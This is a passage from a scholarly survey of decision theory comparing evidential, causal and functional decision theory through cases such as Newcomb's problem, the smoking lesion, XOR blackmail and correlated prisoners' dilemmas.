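Meek and Glymour's proposal, that EDT and CDT differ only over whether an act is an intervention, would let everyone use the same rule. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, writes it as

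Σ_y P(y | decide(x)) × V(decide(x), y)

where decide(x) is a genuine decision to do x, y is a possible state of the world, and V is the value of making that decision in that state. Mathematically, this is EDT. But if a genuine decision is an intervention, it has no causes in common with earlier events and so should not be evidence about them. Ada should then defect, as under CDT.

Since Ada usually follows her disposition, she has good reason to doubt that she is intervening. Stern suggests that a defender of the proposal could reply that an act influenced by other factors in the model is not a genuine choice, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, Ada should ask which act would be best if she were intervening, even if she thinks she probably isn't.

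Stern's first objection is that an intervention can still be evidence about something it does not affect, if the agent already knows about a later event. Suppose that before someone decides whether to tamper with the barometer, a reliable informant tells her it will read low. She can regard her decision as an intervention, and it has no common cause with the storm. But the low reading, which she already knows about, is a common effect of tampering and storms. As before, the probability of a storm is 0.3 if she tampers and 1 if she doesn't.

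If she loses 10 units in a storm and 1 unit by tampering, tampering is worth −4 and leaving the barometer alone is worth −10. She should therefore tamper with the barometer in the hope of finding that there is no storm. Under CDT, tampering would waste a unit, since it does not affect the weather.

In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. The cause could be either smoking or a genetic condition, and the baby's prospects are better if the cause is smoking. Taking up smoking would therefore be good news about the baby's genes, but it would not change them.

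Stern's second objection uses a more realistic case than oracles, which we might dismiss as too far-fetched. Suppose two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. One gives each event a probability of 0.8, the other 0.4, and both treat the events as independent. You know that one meteorologist is right but have no idea which, so you give bad air a probability of 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should put more trust in the meteorologist who gave 0.8, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai rises to about 0.67, even though you are still sure that neither event influences the other and that they have no common cause.

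The same thing can happen to prisoners. Suppose Ada is sure that her choice and Bea's are causally unconnected, but doesn't know whether prisoners generally cooperate with probability 0.8 or 0.4. If she thinks the two probabilities are equally likely to be right, the probability that Bea cooperates is 0.67 if Ada cooperates and 0.5 if she defects. Ada's choice is evidence about prisoners in general, and so about Bea, even if it is an intervention.

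### Stern's repair

Stern thinks that the proposal can work if we add a requirement about the chances of genuine choices. He considers two:

- the agent must be certain how likely she is to choose each option
- all her options must be equally likely

Under the first requirement, choosing an option gives the agent no evidence about which set of probabilities is right, because every set assigns the same probability to her choosing it. This resolves the case of the meteorologists but not that of the barometer, because someone can be certain of the probabilities and still know that the reading will be low.

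The second requirement deals with both. In the barometer example, learning that the reading will be low raises the probability of tampering from 0.5 to about 0.77. The options are then no longer equally likely, so the agent has no genuine choice. Stern suggests that she instead consider what to do if something unrelated to her choice had fixed the reading. The reading is then no longer a common effect of tampering and storms, so the probability of a storm is 0.3 whatever she does, and she should leave the barometer alone.

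This view of choice is demanding, because people often come to a decision already inclined one way by their upbringing or personality, and it seems odd to conclude that they are not really choosing. Stern recognises this and does not claim to have shown that the requirement is correct. He argues that it is attractive because it solves both problems.

Even if we accept the repair, the resulting relation does not chain. Treating acts as interventions rules out a common cause of the act and the outcome, and Stern's requirement rules out knowledge of their common effects. The heater example involves neither, yet the chain from button to dial to heater still fails.

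### Interventions as additional evidence

Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities CDT uses are themselves conditional probabilities. Someone who learns that X has the value x should condition on that fact, but someone who learns that an intervention gave X that value has learned more and should condition on the intervention as well.

To see how this works for the twins, consider the two possible dispositions. If the disposition is cooperative, Bea cooperates with probability 0.9, and otherwise she cooperates with probability 0.1. These probabilities stay the same if we also condition on Ada's act. After observing that Ada cooperated, we weight them by how likely each disposition now is:

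0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If an intervention made Ada cooperate, we keep the original weights:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Both calculations average the same conditional probabilities. Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a form of EDT in which the agent uses her total evidence. That evidence often includes that she alone brought about the act.

We still need to know which factors to hold at their original probabilities. The twins' disposition qualifies because it is a cause of Ada's act, and we could not learn that from correlations alone. Huber points out that we can instead use all the exogenous variables, those that nothing else in the model influences. We then only have to know which variables are exogenous, not how the others affect one another.

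But this creates another difficulty, because in the models Huber has in mind, the exogenous variables determine everything else, including the act. If they make Ada cooperate, conditioning on them and on her defecting means conditioning on something with probability zero. Huber acknowledges that some of the conditional probabilities may be undefined. He assumes that the usual precautions apply, and notes that one can always consult the causal model. If so, we still need the causal model, which the reduction was supposed to make unnecessary.

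Huber's proposal does not change any probability of the form P(y | do(x)), so causal dependence chains in the same cases as before, even if we describe it as a kind of conditioning.

### Conditional causal decision theory

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed a theory that puts both relations into a single weight. If an act A has the possible consequences C₁, C₂ and so on, with values v(C₁), v(C₂) and so on, then A is worth

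Σᵢ P(A brings about Cᵢ | A) × v(Cᵢ)

In conditional causal decision theory, the agent supposes that she performs the act, as under EDT, and then asks how likely the act is to cause each consequence. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that the causal part makes no difference.

The main example is the choice between smoking and quitting. The outcomes have the following values.

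| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1 | 11 |
| Quitting | 0 | 10 |

Suppose that 60% of smokers and 20% of those who quit get cancer, which shortens their lives. An agent values smoking at 1 and the longer life without cancer at 10. If smoking causes the cancer, the expected value of smoking is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and that of quitting is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agent should quit according to both causal and evidential decision theory.

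Now suppose that a gene causes both the smoking and the cancer. Edgington thought that under her theory the agent should smoke. She reasoned that a short life is never the result of smoking, and calculated a value of 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting. Mohajeri objects that this calculation does not follow Edgington's own formula. The consequence is a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking causes the pleasure, so it helps to bring about this consequence whenever the consequence occurs. The weights are therefore 0.6 and 0.4 as before, and the agent should quit.

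Mohajeri gives a general argument that the weights P(A brings about C | A) are the same as EDT's weights, P(C | A). An act can't bring about a consequence that doesn't occur, so P(A brings about C | A) is at most P(C | A). The two are equal if each consequence includes something the act causes, and if causing part of a consequence counts as influencing the whole. He argues that we can always meet the first condition by describing the consequences in enough detail, and that adding details the agent doesn't care about should not change her choice.

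The assumption about parts is itself a principle of composition, and it is open to doubt. Mohajeri's principle implies that the dog bite influences the larger event consisting of a left-handed press and an explosion, though the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb explodes. Likewise, smoking makes a difference to the smoker's pleasure but not to how long the smoker lives.

He has another argument that does not use this assumption. The weights in an average must add up to 1, as the probabilities P(C | A) do. If the act brings about some consequence less often than that consequence occurs, the weights in Edgington's formula add up to less than 1, and the result is not an average. Anyone who rejects the assumption about parts has to say how to distribute the missing weight. Distributing it according to the gene's probability given the act gives EDT, and using the gene's original probability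 gives ordinary CDT.

Edgington told Mohajeri that her own calculation was not a proper average, but she hoped to find a proper one that fitted the rest of her paper. Mohajeri's argument does not affect the version of CDT based on do(a), which still recommends smoking.

### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price has argued for a more ambitious reduction, in which an agent's causal beliefs are about what her acts would be evidence for when she considers them as options. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) describes EDT and CDT as the subjective and objective sides of the same thing.

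*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) develops the argument from an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. For months, a man has found that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it, even though the sender sealed the envelope long before.

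If saying "Click!" costs twopence, this becomes a Newcomb problem. A causal decision theorist would keep the twopence, because saying "Click!" cannot change what is in the envelope. Price and Liu ask how she knows saying it has no causal influence. She might have a test for causation that does not mention rational choice, such as that causes never come after their effects. But then she has to explain why a rational agent should care about causation in that sense when ignoring it would leave him with fewer bills. Alternatively, she might define causes as whatever it is rational to use as means. But then she can't appeal to causation to settle what is rational in this case.

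Price and Liu do not accept every correlation as a reason to act. In the case of the smoking gene, they argue that people who give up smoking to lower their chance of cancer will have the gene as often as smokers do. The quitters' reason for quitting screens off the correlation between smoking and the gene, so they lose the pleasure of smoking without lowering their chance of cancer.

The same question applies to the twins. If people who cooperate in order to have a cooperative partner still match their partners 82% of the time, they will do better on average than those who defect. By Price and Liu's standard, Ada should then cooperate. But if this reason for cooperating is independent of the twins' shared disposition, Bea will cooperate half the time whatever Ada does, and Ada should defect.

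### Lewis's opposing view

Lewis took both boxes and thought the causal facts justified this. Price reports that Lewis held he would be a thousand poorer if he took only one, and that Lewis called the dispute a standoff because each side could consistently keep its view.

Price and Liu reply that Lewis's statement about what would have happened is as disputable as his statement about causes. A defender of one-boxing can insist that if Lewis had taken one box, the predictor would have put the million in it.

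Price also argues that Lewis treated chance and causation inconsistently. Lewis held that our degrees of belief should normally follow the known chances, but he allowed exceptions. If a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails, it would be foolish to bet on heads at even odds. Price thinks that the predictor's record in Newcomb's problem is similar evidence, so an agent should let it override her ordinary causal beliefs and take one box. Another option, based on Ned Hall's view of chance, is to regard the causal relations in such a case as unusual and conclude that taking one box does cause the million to be there, in which case she should also take one box.

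The analogy does not settle the dispute. Someone who ignores the crystal ball will be wrong about the coin, but taking both boxes need not involve any mistaken belief. A person who takes both expects the blue box to be empty, and it usually is. She accepts the evidence but denies that it gives her a reason to take one box. Lewis could therefore take the crystal ball's evidence into account and still choose both boxes without contradicting himself.

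Fernandes's *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* connects causation with evidence more cautiously. On her account, A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, after proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For example, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that she will.

Fernandes leaves open whether causation is anything more than this. The connection explains why causal knowledge is useful: it helps people make decisions that are evidence of the outcomes they want. She also argues that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence of past outcomes they are seeking. Causes therefore can't come after their effects, so choosing one box would not cause the earlier prediction.

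### Chains that change point of view

Defining causation in terms of an agent's evidence doesn't make it chain either. Deciding to press the heater's button in order to move the dial is good evidence that the dial will move, but deciding to press it in order to start the heater is still no evidence that the heater will run.

Correlated players can also create a causal loop. Suppose the twins' choices still match when each cooperates to get the other to cooperate, and we follow Price in calling this correlation causation. Then, from Ada's point of view, Ada's cooperating causes Bea to cooperate, and from Bea's point of view, Bea's cooperating causes Ada to cooperate. If both claims describe the same causal graph, the two acts cause each other, which is the loop Spohn introduced a common cause to avoid.

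We could instead say that each claim holds only from the deciding player's point of view. This removes the loop, but it also prevents us from joining Ada's claim about what her act brings about to Bea's claim about what hers does. A chain from one player's choice to another's would have to change point of view halfway, and neither player would have reason to accept its conclusion.

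## Replacing both relations with dependence through a shared decision procedure

The loop between the twins disappears if neither choice depends on the other and both depend on something the twins share. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that this is the twins' decision procedure. They treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent compares what would happen if her procedure returned one act with what would happen if it returned another, supposing that everything else that depends on the procedure's output changes with it.

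Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, a working calculator on the other side of the world will too, though neither influences the other. They may not even share a relevant cause, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

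### A one-way chain for the twins

Write F for the output of the twins' procedure. Under FDT, an agent chooses the act a with the highest E[U | do(F = a)]. The graph is the earlier one with the disposition replaced by the procedure:

Ada's act ← procedure → Bea's act

Both acts then affect Ada's payoff. Suppose each twin follows the procedure's output with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. Ada gets 2 if Bea cooperates, plus 1 if Ada defects. If the output is "cooperate", her expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.9. If it is "defect", her expected payoff is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 = 1.1.

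| | What Ada does in the calculation | Value of cooperating minus value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Sets her act | −1 |
| EDT | Learns her act | 0.28 |
| FDT | Sets the procedure's output | 0.8 |

FDT agrees with EDT here, but for a different reason. Under EDT, Ada's act is evidence about the procedure's output, which is in turn evidence about Bea's act, and the evidence weakens at both steps, to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under FDT, Ada's decision sets the output, so only the second step matters. The two theories can therefore disagree even about twins. If each twin followed the procedure with probability 0.8, their acts would match with probability 0.68, which is below the 0.75 that EDT requires. Ada should then defect under EDT but cooperate under FDT, since her expected payoff is 1.8 if the procedure outputs cooperation and 1.2 if it outputs defection.

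All the arrows now run from the procedure through the choices to the payoffs, so the chain composes as a causal chain does. It can also fail as a causal chain can. If the procedure's output only moved the heater's dial from 0 to 1, the heater would not depend on that output. Spohn's models that include the decision situation have a similar shape, but his extra variable is one agent's state of mind, while the procedure is a function that both twins compute. Both accounts can use the same graph, which has no arrow from one twin's act to the other's.

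### The smoking lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, the lesion leads people to smoke by making them love smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. As before, the agent should abstain under EDT and smoke under CDT. She should also smoke under FDT, because whether the lesion causes cancer does not depend on a prediction of her decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion changes what the agent wants. People with and without it therefore run the procedure on different inputs, and the agent can't tell which inputs are hers. She has the lesion with probability p. Setting the procedure's output to "smoke" on the inputs of someone who loves smoking doesn't change p. It gains her $1,000 if she has the lesion and nothing if she doesn't, because without it, different inputs determine her act. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000.

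Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless recommend abandoning the example. In a population of people who follow EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that puts them off smoking would not exist.

### XOR blackmail

They prefer a case that Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein, called XOR blackmail after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

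- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter

Once she receives the letter, paying would mean that there are no termites, and refusing would mean that there are. Under EDT she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. Under CDT she refuses, because paying costs $1,000 and doesn't affect whether there are termites.

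The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, since paying remains good news even for someone who knows her own mind perfectly. This makes the case more damaging to EDT than the smoking lesion, and perhaps more damaging than Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of recommending that people manage the news. But they argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because other theories, including FDT, agree with EDT there.

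Under FDT, the homeowner refuses to pay. Her procedure's output affects whether the predictor sends the letter, but not whether the house has termites. Let t be the probability of termites. If her procedure returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000t on average. If it returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t), because she then gets the letter only when there are no termites. If t is 1%, the average losses are $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, charge the payer $1,000 even when there are termites, although no letter would arrive in that case. Refusing still loses less after this is corrected.

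The letter is a common effect of the procedure and the termites, just as a low barometer reading is a common effect of tampering and storms. Once we know the letter has arrived, the procedure's output is evidence about the termites. If the homeowner set the output to "pay" and then conditioned on the letter, she would be certain that her house was sound, and she would pay. Under FDT, she avoids this by using the letter only to identify which output she is choosing (the one for the case where a letter comes), without conditioning on it. Setting the procedure instead of the act is therefore not enough to produce FDT's recommendation not to pay.

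### Where each theory conditions or intervenes

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate these two features of FDT. They use mechanised graphs like those of Hammond and colleagues, in which each ordinary variable has a "mechanism" variable for how it is determined. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the main path is

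decision ← decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

and the decision also affects the payoff directly. The theories use this graph in different ways:

- Under EDT, the agent conditions on the decision. This is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction and the payoff.
- Under CDT, she sets the decision, which deletes the arrow from the rule and leaves the prediction as it was.
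- Under FDT, she sets the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

A second difference appears when both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if the prediction was that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. The agent sees the million, so she learns nothing new about the box from her choice. She should therefore take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT, but only the second box under FDT. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that people who would take both average $11,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 average $990,010.

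A theory is "updateful" if the agent conditions on what she has observed, and "updateless" if she evaluates whole decision rules without doing so. Combining this distinction with the three kinds of dependence gives six theories.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
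| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT's recommendation about the transparent boxes comes from being updateless, since updateless CDT gives the same one. Only the twins separate these two theories.

For the twins, MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs and apply the same formula to both. They imagine two programs with identical source code, which a computer translates into a decision rule for each. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause of the two rules. Setting Ada's rule means changing the translation on her side only, so Bea's rule stays the same and Ada should defect. In the logical graph, setting Ada's rule means supposing that the code translates differently everywhere, so an arrow runs from Ada's rule to Bea's and Ada should cooperate.

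FDT thus amounts to setting the rule, ignoring observations and using a logical graph. MacDermott and colleagues do not claim to justify the logical graph, and they say FDT has an epistemic problem. A causal decision theorist could in principle learn what she needs to know by assigning acts at random to people like herself and recording what happens, as long as no predictor could foresee the assignments. But nobody has described an experiment that would reveal an arrow in the logical graph.

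Mechanised graphs do remove one loop. If the prediction depended on the agent's decision, and she saw the prediction before deciding, each would depend on the other. Someone who took one box only when the million was missing would always prove the predictor wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, which settles what she would do in either case.

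But their logical graph for the twins takes Ada's point of view, so the arrow runs from her rule to Bea's. In Bea's graph it would run the other way, and combining the two graphs would restore the loop. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by having both twins depend on one function. They say in a footnote that they introduce the function only to simplify the exposition, as an alternative to saying that the decision makers depend on each other. But the choice matters for chains between players, because the version with a shared function has no loop.

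### When two procedures count as the same

Procedures don't have to be alike in every detail to count as shared, just as calculators of different designs can compute the same sum. A predictor doesn't need to run a copy of the agent either. In one of Levinstein and Soares's cases, Death finds people by looking them up in an appointment book. Someone who believes the book is reliable should treat its entry for her as depending on her own procedure.

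However, a prediction can be reliable without depending on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye color. Levinstein and Soares conclude that a blue-eyed agent who follows FDT should take both boxes, because her procedure's output makes no difference to the prediction.

Many predictors fall in between. One might use a personality test, another a school report or an accent. They could all be equally accurate, so an agent cannot use accuracy to determine which of their predictions depend on her procedure. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between procedures and that nobody has a full one.

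The same difficulty arises with a twin who is merely similar. Suppose that Ada always does what her procedure returns, and that her cooperating raises the probability that Bea cooperates by 0.64, as before. Under EDT this is enough to conclude that she should cooperate. Under FDT the source of the 0.64 also matters. If it all comes from shared reasoning, cooperating is worth 0.28 more than defecting. But suppose that only 0.34 comes from shared reasoning, and that the other 0.30 comes from an upbringing that inclines both twins to cooperate without making them reason alike. By setting the output to "cooperate", Ada then gains 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 from Bea and loses 1, so she should defect. She could not work out how to divide the 0.64 from records of how often the twins choose alike.

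### Supposing that a mathematical fact is false

If the procedure returns "defect" when it runs on Ada's inputs, it could not have returned "cooperate", any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. So to follow FDT, Ada has to suppose something impossible when she considers at least one of her options. Schwarz raises three problems with this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an expanded version of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

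Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction from it. Since everything follows from a contradiction, supposing a false output in this way would imply that the opaque box is both full and empty.

Blocking this inference also makes the agent's probabilities incoherent, because the agent remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one of Joyce's theorems, which derives expected utility from conditions on rational preference, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

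His third problem is what to hold fixed. Suppose the procedure returns "defect" both in Ada's dilemma and in one with payoffs ten times as large. If Ada supposes that it returns "cooperate" in her dilemma, does it still return "defect" in the other? If that output changes too, she may have to choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a theory of such suppositions is FDT's main disadvantage compared with CDT, but they consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Agents also need to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would change with the procedure's output. The analogy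 works until Ada learns what her procedure returns, at which point she is more like a mathematician who has seen a proof that settles the conjecture.

Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent supposes that she uses a different function. They reply that the predictor examined the function she really uses, so she would still have to work out what the predictor would have done if that function had behaved differently. This reply is unconvincing for predictors, because if the agent had been a different kind of person all along, the predictor would have examined that person. But it is a good one for twins, because Bea would have been the same even if Ada had been different. Updateless CDT has the same limitation in MacDermott and colleagues' table,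 where it recommends taking one box but defecting against a twin.

### Where the chain leads

Schwarz also rejects some of FDT's recommendations. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz objects that the man has already received one, so he can no longer avoid it. One defender of FDT replied that the person considering the demand might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

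In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the procedure returned "no children", his father would probably have had none. Under FDT the man should therefore have children, although he already exists and they will only make his life worse.

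The father's choice depends on the procedure, and the son's existence depends on the father's choice, so the son's existence depends on the procedure. A commenter replied that if fathers and sons were certain to choose alike, nobody could be in this position, because the same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation and the line could never have started. Schwarz answered that he meant an imperfect match, which makes the situation possible. In that version, he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT.

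### Whether the relation is evidential after all

If Ada doesn't yet know what her procedure will return, she could treat its output as evidence instead of setting it. In the twins' graph, nothing influences the output, so learning it gives Ada the same expected payoffs as setting it, 1.9 and 1.1. Her payoff's subjunctive dependence on the procedure is then ordinary evidential dependence on the procedure's output.

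Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters hope for an evidential version of FDT along these lines, but that nobody has defined probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements. Levinstein and Soares note that an agent's conditional probabilities partly reveal the dependencies. MacDermott and colleagues call updateless EDT "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT. To follow updateless EDT, an agent only needs to observe how people with different rules fare. It also recommends refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, because before any letter arrives, the homeowner's rule is no evidence about termites.

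According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateless EDT and FDT seem to diverge only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If a gene leads people to adopt the rule "smoke" and also gives them cancer, having that rule is evidence of cancer. If cancer is bad enough, the agent should then abstain under updateless EDT but smoke under FDT. Evidence can replace subjunctive dependence only when nothing influences both the rule and the outcome, and checking this requires a graph.

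### Which arrows to draw

Two examples in *Cheating Death in Damascus* show how much the recommended choice depends on the graph. In the first, from the philosopher Andy Egan, someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways. An arrow therefore runs from her decision procedure to the trait, and she should not press the button.

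The second is Joyce's case of an assassin who is considering whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10 and missing him is worth −30. A lesion found in 20% of people steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Someone who shoots therefore has the lesion with probability 2/3, so under EDT shooting is worth about −16.7 and she should not do it.

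Levinstein and Soares argue that a lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, so it must influence the act by another route. In one version they work out, some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever their procedure returns. The output matters only for the rest, 20% of whom have the lesion. For them, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so under FDT the assassin should shoot. Levinstein and Soares add that filling in the details differently could lead to different answers, and that the psychopath's button could also be modeled this way. The trait would then no longer depend on the procedure, and someone who had thought it unlikely that she was a psychopath might have reason to press the button.

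In both cases a trait is correlated with an act, and FDT's recommendation depends on whether the trait is downstream of the procedure. Once we have drawn the graph, chains from the procedure to the payoffs follow the ordinary rules for causal chains. But FDT moves the problem of composition into the choice of graph. To draw the graph, we must first decide which other people's choices depend on the procedure, and neither the correlations nor any known experiment can settle that.

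## How theories that mix the two relations are tested

If neither correlations nor experiments can settle which graph is right, we need other ways to judge a decision theory. We can ask whether its recommendations seem right in particular cases, whether they change when we redescribe the same problem, whether someone could exploit its followers, and how well its followers do on average.

### Verdicts on cases

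In the cases where EDT and CDT disagree, people's intuitions divide along the same lines as the theories. People who find it obvious that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem are usually thinking about what the act can cause, while those who find it obvious that one should take one box are thinking about what the act indicates. So neither intuition is independent evidence for the theory it supports. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the debate a "stalemate" because both theories face well-known counterexamples, most of them controversial.

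People can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reason for it. The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that an agent should not choose an act if another would do better no matter how the things she can't influence turn out. Spencer and Wells also recommend taking both boxes in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, but they argue that this principle is false.

A mixed theory can match a set of intuitions by luck. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most successful agents to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. With the numbers used earlier, a weighted theory gives both verdicts if it puts a weight of w = 0.1 on evidential value. But if cancer were twice as bad, EDT would favour abstaining by 11 units instead of 5, and the same agent would abstain. The causal graph is the same in both versions, so the agent smoked in the original only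 because the stakes were low.

In both Newcomb's problem and the twins' case, the sequential form of CDT gives verdicts that depend on when the payment is made, which few people on either side would accept. Theories that treat acts as interventions mostly give the same verdicts as CDT. FDT gives the pair of verdicts that Yudkowsky and Soares want, regardless of the stakes.

Vassend looks beyond Newcomb's problem for cases in which the best act is clearly one that will not influence the outcome the agent wants. He argues that such an act can never be optimal under EDT, even if the agent takes common causes into account. He also thinks a theory should both recommend the right act and explain why it is rational.

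### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

An exploitation argument describes a series of offers that a theory's followers would accept and lose money on. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct one against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

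If he buys a box, it contains money with probability 0.25, so under EDT buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and he should refuse. Under CDT, his choice has no effect on what is in the boxes. He knows the seller left at most one box empty, so the probabilities of money in the two boxes add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he can treat his purchase as evidence, and he realises the box is worth only $0.75.

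Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this expected loss into a certain one. The seller has already made her prediction and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday that purchase is still evidence about what the box contains, so he expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, though he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

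The philosopher Rabinowicz says the bookie in an exploitation argument knows no more than the victim, but the seller here seems to know more. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside.

The seller needs only a small advantage, so she can profit even if the buyer is hard to predict. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will take, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. He then expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. A defender of CDT might say that a rational buyer would make himself unpredictable, for example by tossing a coin, but the seller could empty both boxes if she sees him do that.

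Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the argument uses the buyer's beliefs from before he deliberates. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an act must be best according to the agent's beliefs when he chooses it. Once the buyer settles on a box, he has reason to think it is empty and the other one is full, so he cannot rationally choose either and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that the buyer should still refuse rather than buy, and he loses nothing if he does, but Schwarz could understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance here. Refusing is clearly the sensible choice, but the requirement that an act be best at the time of choice does not itself favour it.

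Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another solution. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each box by the worst of them. He would then refuse to buy but could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Charging an evidential reasoner to stay ignorant

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem richer, but defenders of CDT say this is because the predictor gave them better opportunities. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells therefore looks for a game where everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT still do worse.

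A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor has already predicted whether she will pay, and has set a light as follows:

- on, if the box contains the cheque and the prediction is that she will take it for free
- off, if it contains the invoice and the prediction is that she will pay
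- by tossing another coin in the other two cases

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, her evidential values, excluding the fee, are as follows.

| | Take the box for free | Pay $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the light | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| After seeing that it is on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| After seeing that it is off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

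Under EDT, if she looks, she will want to pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees. She knows this in advance, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Under CDT, she looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

The light is a common effect of the prediction and the box's contents, like the barometer reading in the example about tampering and storms. Her choice is no evidence about the contents until she sees the light, after which her choice is evidence about the prediction and therefore about the contents.

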